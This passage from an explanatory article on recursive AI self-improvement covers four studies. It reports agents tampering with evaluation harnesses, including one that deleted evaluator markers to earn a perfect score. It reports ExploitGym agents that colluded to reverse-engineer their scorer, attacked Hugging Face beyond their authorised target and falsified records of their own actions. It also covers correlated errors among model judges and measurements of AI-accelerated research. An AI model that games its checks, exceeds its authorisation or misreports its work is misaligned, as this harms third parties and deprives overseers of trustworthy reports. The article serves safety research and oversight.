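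The values that the models wrote down were much more stable. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, and no model adopted deception or power-seeking as a value. However, 22 of the 54 runs dropped at least one of four core themes (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) that an earlier version had included. These results are mildly reassuring, but Stroganov measured what the prompts contained rather than how the models behaved. SE-Agent's refusals fell by 45 points without anyone editing a statement of its values.

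Sonnet cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." It tested the new prompt itself on more than 15 scenarios and found no loss of capability compared with a 50-word version. If the longer prompt had protected some behaviour that those scenarios didn't cover, Sonnet would have had no way to find out.

The study is small enough that the result of a single run changes a model's stopping rate for one instruction by 33 percentage points. Each model also acted as its own judge, so "better" means rated better by that model. Stroganov discloses that Claude, which performed well in the study, helped write the paper. Still, the differences in stopping are large, and they matter for safety because each extra change could remove a safe behaviour. In one run, GPT-4o made a hundred changes with no detectable benefit.

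### Why a known failure can keep running

An improvement loop can test a version of an agent, find it unsafe and keep using it. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how this happens with small programs that decide whether an action is authorised. The starting program is correct but slow, because it checks permission before every action. A language model then edits it to make it faster.

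A natural improvement is for the edited program to check a user's permission once, store the result, and check again only if the version number on the user's access token has changed. This version passes every test. Later, the service introduces delegated permission, which someone further up the chain of delegation can withdraw without changing the token. The edited program then keeps acting on the withdrawn permission, while the original still works because it checks every time.

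Zhang and colleagues introduced changes of this kind after four rounds of editing. The new rules made 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol unsafe. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to block permitted actions instead, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. GPT-5.6 Sol is far newer than any model in the misevolution study, so a stronger editor does not guarantee safety. But its programs failed for a different reason: they relied on an assumption that had been true when they passed their tests.

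Such a failure can persist when a search relies on old scores. Zhang and colleagues ran searches that keep an archive of past programs. Some of these searches used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code to choose parents and update the archive. When the search ranked programs by their recorded scores, 22 of 48 runs kept an unsafe program in use through 100 edits. All 22 archives contained a correct alternative, but the unsafe program still ranked first because of its score from before the change.

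Rescoring the archive under the new rules fixed all 22 on the main tests. On further tests that combined events in new ways, 3 of the 48 runs still ended with an unsafe program, compared with 25 under the old scores. Rechecking only the program that the editor would revise next left as many unsafe programs in use as rechecking nothing.

An unsafe version can also stay in place because every proposed replacement fails. The basic update rule keeps the current version when the loop rejects a candidate (vₜ₊₁ = vₜ), which assumes that the current version is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues took 42 programs that were already unsafe and had two editors propose two replacements for each. All the proposals failed in 6 cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and in 8 with Sonnet. In all 14 cases, the basic rule left the unsafe program running, while switching back to the original program restored safety.

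Recovery also depends on which version of the program the editor starts from. Zhang and colleagues gave three other editors the same 42 unsafe programs. After six rounds of revising the current code, 14 were still unsafe, compared with one when the editors worked from the original program instead. The benefit varied by editor, and Devstral 2 repaired all its programs either way.

### Repair, safety tests and rollback

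Shao and colleagues tried several quick repairs. The table compares the original agent with the changed one, with and without the remedy.

| Remedy | Measure | Original | Changed | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further safety training after self-training | Safe answers on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| A note that memories are for reference only | Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
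| The same note, with hand-written memories | Unsafe choices | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| A safety instruction in AFlow's selection step | Malware requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| An instruction to check outside code for safety | Malicious projects refused | No comparison | 7.3% | 69.0% |

None of these measures restored the original level of safety. Further training improved only 13 answers out of 400, which could be chance. The note about memories is more informative because it changed only how the agent was told to treat its memories, not the memories themselves. It recovered 12.5 of the 45 points that SE-Agent had lost, so the framing of the memories probably caused part of the original drop. The instruction to check outside code had the largest effect, but it would also have to be tested on harmless projects to rule out the excessive refusals that Chen and colleagues found in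 their deliberate repairs.

Repair after each round also lets the unsafe version run until it is repaired, unless the loop holds it back. Safety tests in the acceptance rule stop that version before it runs. Shao and colleagues recommend such tests, a permanent log of changes, and a working way to return to an earlier version, but they didn't measure the effect.

Zhang and colleagues studied 288 matched sets of runs across four kinds of authorisation task. When the full set of tests was in place from the start, every run ended with a correct program, and the programs cost on average over 43% less to operate than the originals. Validated rollback did equally well. It returns to an earlier version only if that version passes the current tests, and pauses the system if none does. Using the current tests is important because some versions that had passed the old tests failed the new ones.

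A program also had to complete the work it was permitted to do to count as correct, so it couldn't succeed by refusing everything. The savings don't account for testing, which could use more than the program saves if it runs only briefly. The result also depends on the tests being right. Code can check authorisation because it has definite answers, but a judge has to decide whether a reply to a harmful request was acceptable, and judges make mistakes. A loop that can corrupt its own scores could defeat the safety tests too.

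As with NetEase's protected metrics, small permitted losses can add up if the safety tests compare each candidate only with the previous version. Comparing every candidate with the original, as Zhang and colleagues do when they measure savings, would catch the accumulated loss even if the loss at each step was too small to notice.

How well rollback works depends on what changed. An engineer can delete the memory of one misleading refund, but *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can undo a change to the weights as precisely. In the Absolute-Zero runs, safety declined over 200 steps with no single bad update to remove, so a developer would have to decide how much of the training to discard.

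## An audit of changes that corrupted the evaluation

Safety tests and rollback work only if the scores behind them are accurate. Agent 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine earned a perfect score by removing the markers that its evaluator looked for, and the researchers noticed because they were studying that check. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang and colleagues looked for such edits in ordinary runs by having a language model audit the published records of five systems. The model flagged something in 84.6% of one system's iterations, though how serious that is depends on how often the model was wrong.

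### Where an edit acts and what it breaks

Wang and colleagues classify each suspect edit by where in the loop it acts and which obligation it breaks. An edit can act in any of five places, which they call roles. Execution runs a version, evaluation turns its output into scores, selection determines which versions to keep, recording saves versions and results, and propagation passes code, memory or results to later iterations. The table lists the seven obligations, with examples from the invented refund shop.

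| Obligation | What has to be true | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A score measures what its name claims | The score for correct decisions counts any reply that mentions the refund rules |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | A pass rate of 75% goes into the log as 94% |
| Procedural integrity | A calculation or decision follows the set procedure | The procedure calls for the average of three runs, but the code takes the best |
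| Authorisation and access | The program uses only what it has permission to use | The agent opens the answers to the held-out requests |
| Protected files and state | Protected items keep their contents | An edit changes the list of correct decisions |
| Provenance | Each result belongs to the right version and run | Version 12's score appears under version 13 |
| Completeness | Everything required is there at the time of judging | Requests that time out drop out of the total |

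For example, a large and mostly harmless change might include two lines that replace the measured accuracy with 100% just before the program saves it. That edit happens during recording and breaks representational fidelity, because the saved figure no longer matches the measured one.

An auditor can answer both questions by comparing the code before and after the edit, without deciding what the agent intended or whether the edit helped the agent. This makes the labels easier to apply but also makes the category much wider than the word "tampering" suggests. For example, the category includes a bug that records a good result under the wrong version, even though it hurts the version that earned the result.

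### Planting edits to test the auditors

Real edits don't come with verified labels, so real runs alone can't show how accurate an auditor is. Wang and colleagues borrowed fault seeding from software testing, where engineers plant known bugs and count how many a test finds. They took recorded changes from Hyperagents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the workflow search AFlow, and had GPT-5.6 Sol insert one to five pairs of edits into each.

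The two edits in a pair go in the same place and appear to do the same job, but only one breaks an obligation. In the refund shop, each might add a summary of the test results, one covering all 200 requests and the other leaving out those that timed out. Because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the harmless edit too, an auditor can't score well just by recognising that model's style.

Each auditor did two tasks. In classification, it judged whether particular lines were tampering. In localisation, it searched the whole change for tampering, and the change could span many files. Recall is the share of planted tampering that the auditor found, and the false-alarm rate is the share of planted harmless edits that it flagged.

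| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Localisation recall | False alarms | Cost of localisation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |
| Random guessing | 49.6% | 7.6% | 8.5% | None |

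Recall means little by itself. The small Qwen model, for example, found 83.4% of the tampering but also flagged four out of five harmless edits.

The auditors were better at detecting tampering than at identifying what was wrong with the edit. In the localisation test, Luna chose the right role for roughly 54% of the tampering it found, and the right obligation for roughly 61%. Wang and colleagues still used Luna for the real runs because it costs about 3% as much as Sol.

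### What the auditor flagged in published runs

Luna examined each iteration of the systems' main runs once. A finding is an edit, or part of one, that it labelled as tampering.

| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Role in which findings were concentrated | Average findings in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Execution (42%) | Unknown |
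| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | Evaluation (59%) | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | Recording (30%) | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | Execution (41%) | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | Evaluation (38%) | 0.3 |

ScientistOne is an automated research system whose agents can change the files and settings they work with, but it doesn't rewrite its own harness. Its rates are rough because they come from only 17 findings in about 54 iterations. The breakdown by role is rough for every system because Luna gets the role wrong nearly half the time.

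Wang and colleagues measured how long the flagged edits lasted by tracing each best agent back through its parents and counting the edits that were still active. In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some edits from the first ten iterations were still active at the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. The public records for ADAS don't contain enough information to trace its agents' parents.

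This doesn't show that selection favours tampering, because an agent inherits its ancestors' edits unless a later edit removes them. At 0.94 findings per iteration, a hyperagent descended through five or six average edits would carry about 5.2 findings by inheritance alone. The result does suggest that an early mistake matters more than a late one, because much of the run builds on the early one.

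A separate experiment with Hyperagents by Roesner and Kohno, described by Pu and colleagues, gives firmer evidence that a fault can persist after its cause is removed. Roesner and Kohno included benchmark tasks with self-signed security certificates, which a program would normally reject. The meta agent added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary held-out tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

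### How far to trust the rates

It is tempting to correct the rates with Luna's known error rates. If a test has recall r and false-alarm rate f, and it flags a share q of cases, then the true share is

(q − f) / (r − f)

For ADAS, this gives (0.846 − 0.063) / (0.749 − 0.063) ≈ 1.14, which would mean that 114% of iterations contained tampering. The correction fails because r and f apply to single planted edits, and one iteration can contain many real edits, each of which is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose an iteration contains 15 harmless edits, and Luna has an independent 6.3% chance of flagging each one. It would then flag at least one edit in

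1 − 0.937¹⁵ ≈ 62%

of such iterations. That is almost exactly the rate for the Darwin Gödel Machine, in an example with no tampering at all.

The example probably overstates the problem. The planted harmless edits look like tampering, so they should be harder to tell from it than an ordinary edit, such as a better command for viewing files. Luna also doesn't flag everything. It missed a quarter of the planted tampering and flagged nothing in more than 80% of AFlow's iterations, although AFlow's changes may be smaller.

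The share of findings that are correct also depends on how common tampering is. If 5% of edits broke an obligation, Luna would correctly flag 3.7% of all edits and wrongly flag 6.0%, so about six in ten findings would be false. If 30% of edits broke one, only about one in six findings would be false. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of Luna's findings by hand, but the main text doesn't give the share that held up. That share would be more useful for judging the rates in real runs than any of the scores on planted edits.

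The planted edits may also make Luna look better than it is, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family, wrote them. Tampering that neither model would recognise is unlikely to be in the test, so Luna's recall in real runs could be well below 74.9%. Family isn't the only factor, though, since Claude Opus 5, which is from a different family, had the highest classification accuracy.

Even when the audit correctly finds that a change corrupted the evaluation, the benchmark score may still be right, because the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents both keep their evaluators outside the loop. Many of the evaluation edits in Hyperagents may therefore have affected the agents' own analysis, such as the code they wrote to track scores across generations. Errors in that analysis can still lead to bad edits in the next round, and they sometimes distort the official score too, as with agent 114.

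Finally, a definition that ignores intent counts careless edits along with deliberate ones. That is reasonable for checking whether a result is sound, because a total that omits failed tasks is wrong whatever the reason. But it makes the rates a poor measure of how often agents try to cheat. In the alignment-repair experiments, a monitor that looked for cheating found it in 2.4% of proposed methods. The two studies used different agents and rules, so they aren't directly comparable, but their different definitions probably explain much of the gap between 2.4% and 63.1%.

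The audit gives good reason to inspect these runs more closely, but it is weak evidence for any particular rate of corrupting changes. Researchers could test a finding more directly by reversing the flagged edit and scoring the system again with an untouched evaluator. If the reversal removes the gain from the reported score but leaves the held-out score the same, the gain was false.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

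Luna's possible blind spots illustrate a wider problem with using models to check other models. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) argues that an audit needs both new tasks and a grader that doesn't share the systematic errors of the judge used during development. The paper found that, of 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, 60% tested on tasks that had played no part in selection. But if a judge from the same model family grades those tasks, the audit may repeat the errors that guided the search. The paper cites a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while the model's accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same.

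The overlap is greatest when an agent writes its own tests. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) compares the results of those tests with the agent's score on a hidden evaluation. It uses the term "verifier–deployment gap" for cases where the agent's own results stay high while the hidden score is low, falling or unable to recover.

Using a different model as the judge helps, but less than one might expect. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark other models' written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. They measured how alike each judge and the model it judged were with this formula:

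similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how accurate the models are. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so that much agreement isn't evidence that they work in similar ways. The measure also counts models as more similar when they choose the same wrong answer, but not when they choose different wrong answers.

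Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy and found that all nine judges still gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged that the smaller Qwen2.5-7B got 71% of the answers right and that Llama-3.1-70B got 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the questions with known answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

A judge will mark a mistake as correct if it would have made the same one itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that judges therefore overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and underrate stronger ones. Once the target system in an improvement loop becomes better than its judge, some of its real improvements will look like errors to the judge, and the acceptance rule may reject them.

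Goel and colleagues found that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. The models they tested are now old, but newer results fit that pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

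Suppose two judges are each wrong on 8% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64% of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on

0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 4.8%

of cases. The second judge therefore misses about 60% of the errors that the first one misses. Hossain and colleagues also express the loss as an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

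Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The three frontier models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges made from five small open models had a lower correlation, 0.21, but were still equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges.

Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models. Adding five small open models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the three-model frontier panel had the more accurate majority vote, 93.3% compared with 91.5%, because the smaller models make many more mistakes.

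Changing the type of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and decision models, another kind of automated judge, make correlated errors. It tested only two decision models, and neither this study nor Hossain and colleagues' measured how well judges find tampering in code, so the exact correlations may not hold for that task. Where a script can recompute a score from the raw outputs, it is a better check than another model's judgment.

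### The agents that wanted to understand the scorer

The audit of harness edits can't show an agent's intent, but an incident in July 2026 gives better evidence because investigators could read the agents' reasoning. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a security benchmark in which an agent must exploit one specified vulnerability in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. About 1,200 agents that should have been working alone found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

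The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

The agents had been instructed to break into the program, but within hours they found a way to produce the proof without doing so. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the proof and fail them for cheating. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have passed with what they already had. Instead, they spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

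METR classified 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour by their reasons for joining. Of these, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding or reaching the scorer was the main reason for about 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main reason for about 30%. The two reasons overlap because an agent might study earlier attempts to learn how the benchmark had scored them.

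These agents were taking a test, not modifying another system, but the incident still matters for improvement loops. Like agent 114, the agents in ExploitGym couldn't see the code that checked them, but they went looking for it. They also had a strong incentive to cheat, because the benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. An honest agent could therefore pass at most 60% to 70% of the tasks. An acceptance rule based on such a benchmark would favour any version that cheated successfully.

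Unlike many of the edits that Luna flagged, this behaviour is hard to explain as carelessness. One agent reasoned that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Others recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. METR found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did. About 7% of the records also contained small tests in which agents had falsified the account of their own actions, so a feedback agent that treats traces as reliable could be misled.

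The evidence about motives also has a weakness, because there was far too much material for people to read and METR left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased OpenAI model ran nearly all the rest. The investigators didn't have time to check the classification of motives carefully, and they found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

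In one case, an agent submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second Sol agent to review the case, it replied that the first agent may have overstated how concerning the behaviour was.

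## AI-assisted research at frontier laboratories and the thresholds set for it

At a frontier laboratory, a company that trains the most capable models, the improvement loop involves most of the organisation. People decide what the next model should be good at and which ideas get computing time. The current model writes much of the code, runs experiments, reads their logs and helps to prepare training data. Each cycle produces a new model, which the staff use to build the next one.

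People still make many of the decisions in AI-assisted research, so it isn't a closed loop. But each model helps build the next one, which is rare among the loops described so far. A stronger Claude is a better assistant to the people building its successor, whereas AlphaEvolve's faster kernel made Gemini cheaper to train but no better at finding kernels. The fullest measurements of how much AI assistance speeds up progress come from Anthropic.

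### What Anthropic counts

Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, a figure cited in Salvaggio's otherwise sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). By September the share was above 90%, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), which reports on an amended filing for the company's share offering. The filing also says that each engineer contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day from July to September as in 2024.

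Anthropic also measures how much of its overall AI research and development Claude "led", which was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) explains that Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the ratings could miss problems that models from the same family tend to overlook.

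None of these figures measures progress directly. A company can produce 45 times as much code without improving its models 45 times as fast, because some of the code is trivial and some of the work isn't code. In July, Anthropic was reporting eight times as much merged code per person. Thomas Kwa of METR used that figure to argue, in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), that under standard economic assumptions coding agents alone had more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers.

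Staff give much higher estimates. In informal polls on Slack, employees with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Such answers are weak evidence, but even if they were right, the company as a whole could be moving much more slowly. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then

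overall speed = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

With s = 12 and p = 0.55, the overall speedup is about 2. Making that 55% of the work infinitely fast would raise it only to 2.2, because the other 45% would still take as long as before.

### How METR measured the pace

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the assessment at length. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but added that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

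The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI created to combine many benchmarks into one score. The index draws on item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A fitting procedure finds the values that best match all the known scores, which puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. According to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so its values aren't comparable with Epoch's.

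METR compared the rate at which Anthropic's models gained points before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This near-doubling in the rate of gain does not mean that the models became twice as useful.

The estimate relies partly on unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that from released models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Anthropic's own earlier estimates were lower. It put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and at 1.7 times in the system card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 estimate because it includes newer models.

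METR then investigated what had caused the change and was confident that it was not faster growth in training compute. It also examined records of algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents, headcount and which staff had contributed to which advances, and conducted about 15 interviews. METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but it stresses that this figure is uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

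The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of the total pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

### How firm the doubling is

The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and METR acknowledges that this could overstate the real improvement. Developers train models heavily on checkable tasks, especially in coding and maths, and benchmarks can score those same tasks. A model could improve quickly on them but slowly at deciding which experiment is worth running. The qualifier "well-specified tasks" in METR's conclusion is therefore very important, but much of the news coverage omitted it.

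METR says that growth in the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is a return to normal. Mowshowitz, who broadly accepts the result, suggests in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Anthropic's steeper line could partly reflect catching up with OpenAI, which it used to trail on Epoch's index and has now matched. A similar study of OpenAI would help to settle this.

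Readers can't check most of the evidence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact it and removed most of what METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up.

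His second reason is serious, because a public recipe for faster progress would make the problem worse. But the redactions leave the public with the index result, which has a confidence interval, and the 80% figure, which readers mostly have to take on trust. METR's researchers also disagreed among themselves, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

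Salvaggio says that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and that METR is close to the industry it monitors. METR takes no payment for such work, although the companies give it access and free model use. It has also criticised Anthropic before, finding in its review of the February 2026 Risk Report that the company's evidence didn't adequately support its claim that automated research posed very low catastrophic risk. The survey behind the claim was small and vaguely worded, and the summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion for Claude Opus 4.6, based on other evidence.

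That history makes the November result more credible. Neither METR's team nor Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### The objection from compute

Dean Ball, on his blog *Hyperdimensional*, accepts that training compute didn't cause the acceleration but points out that coding agents, automated experiments and synthetic training data all need inference compute, the computing power used to run a finished model. Laboratories have greatly expanded their inference compute since the baseline period. Ball, who now works at OpenAI but writes in his own name, concludes that the amount Anthropic spends limits how far the acceleration can go.

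This is consistent with METR's attribution to AI, because the AI does its work using inference compute, but it changes the forecast. If Claude had become twice as good a researcher at the same cost, the gain would last without further spending, whereas if Anthropic is running many more copies, the next doubling may need a similar increase in chips and power. Both probably contributed, and the redacted figures on agent spending would help to separate them.

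The spending could be part of a loop, since better models bring in more revenue, which buys more compute. Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times in 2026. The faster growth comes largely from Anthropic's rising share of the total, so it will level off unless Anthropic keeps up its own growth rate. This loop is also much slower than one that runs through code, because it depends on customers, chip factories and power stations.

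### When the loop accelerates

A laboratory can make faster progress with AI without entering a process that keeps getting faster. A simple model from the economics of growth shows the difference. Let A stand for research efficiency, the amount of AI capability that the laboratory gets from a given set of resources. Its growth rate is

g = k × A^(a − b)

The constant k sets the starting pace. The exponent a is the return to added research effort. Effort rises in proportion to A because better AI does more of the research. The exponent b is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If a is larger than b, each gain in A speeds up the next. If b is larger, progress continues but slows down.

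Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(a − b), which is about 1.15 when a − b = 0.2 and about 0.87 when a − b = −0.2. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| a − b | Growth rate after each doubling | Second doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | × 1.15 | 10.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | Unchanged | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | × 0.87 | 13.8 months | 20.2 years |

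The second doubling differs by only a few months across the three cases, and noise in the index could easily hide that difference. But ten doublings take more than three times as long in the slowest case as in the fastest. In the top row, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in under eight years, so it must break down at some point.

METR's result doesn't show whether a − b is positive or negative. Suppose a is 0.5 and b is 0.3, and better coding agents give a laboratory a one-time fourfold increase in research effort. The pace doubles, since 4^0.5 = 2. But effort then stays fixed while ideas keep getting harder to find, so each doubling of A cuts the pace by 19%, and after about 3.3 doublings the pace is back to its original level. A measurement taken soon after the agents arrived would still show a doubling of the pace much like Anthropic's. To tell a one-time increase from a self-sustaining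 process, METR would need to repeat the measurement and see whether the pace had kept rising.

Limited compute can turn an accelerating loop into a slowing one. An idea about training usually needs an experiment, and extra researchers, human or artificial, are of little use if they have to wait for chips. Suppose effort and experiment compute matter equally, so that research input is the square root of their product. If compute stays fixed, a falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and a − b falls from 0.2 to −0.05, so the loop slows by about 3% with each doubling. Doubling the compute would give a one-time 19% increase in pace.

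Research can also loosen this constraint. An algorithm that needs half the compute lets the same chips run twice as many experiments. This helps less if the important experiments require models nearly as large as the frontier ones, and ASI-ARCH's results showed how poorly a tiny model's benchmark scores can predict a larger one's. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether laboratories can use small experiments in place of large ones.

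Economists have tried to estimate these quantities from data. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used figures from four laboratories and got opposite results from two reasonable models. In one, research labour could readily replace compute. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two were strong complements, so a shortage of either would hold back research. Whitfill and Tom Cunningham's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration by itself, which in the simple model depends on the sign of a − b.

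METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in its current one. Data centres also take much longer than a year to build, so a constraint could appear soon after the 12 months end.

Forecasts of when AI research will be automated vary. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would be leading most of the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Kwa's eight-parameter model, published in February 2026, predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Todd's method makes the strong assumption that a rise measured over months will continue through the hardest remaining tasks. Kwa's model predates the acceleration that METR measured, so newer data might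 well move its predicted date earlier.

### Weak and strong recursion

Some companies use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback loop in which AI helps produce better AI, while others use it only for AI that improves itself without people, according to Fortune's explainer. Ball proposes the term "weak recursion" for when a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself, as when railways carried the materials for new railways, and "strong recursion" for when a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own.

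By these definitions, METR found good evidence of weak recursion but very little evidence of strong recursion. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Ball suspects that human researchers following goals set by managers very often specify the "well-specified tasks".

The distinction is useful, but people inside a company may not be able to see the boundary. A research team could hand over debugging to AI, then the design of experiments, then the choice of which results to follow up, while still requiring a person's approval at every stage. In the study by He and colleagues, code reviewers approved more changes without comment as the volume grew. People at a laboratory could likewise keep formal control after they had stopped exercising it. Ball wants humans in control "not just in name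 but in actual fact" and supports laws to enforce that, but enforcing them would require a way to distinguish nominal control from actual control.

Ball acknowledges that weak recursion can also be dangerous. METR's review of Anthropic's February report criticized the company for considering full automation but overlooking a large acceleration that could come before it. If dangerous capabilities arrive twice as fast, people have half as much time to build defences, whether humans or AI systems chose the experiments.

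### Arguments over the pace

The main argument for slowing AI development is that safety work needs time to catch up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in a September essay calling for the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic said in its amended filing that models could develop faster than it can build, test and put in place safety measures for them.

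Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that pursuing full autonomy was probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". He reasons that AI works much faster than people, so each task people hand over removes a limit on the loop's speed. This follows if nothing else limits the pace, but experiments can still run only as fast as the hardware allows.

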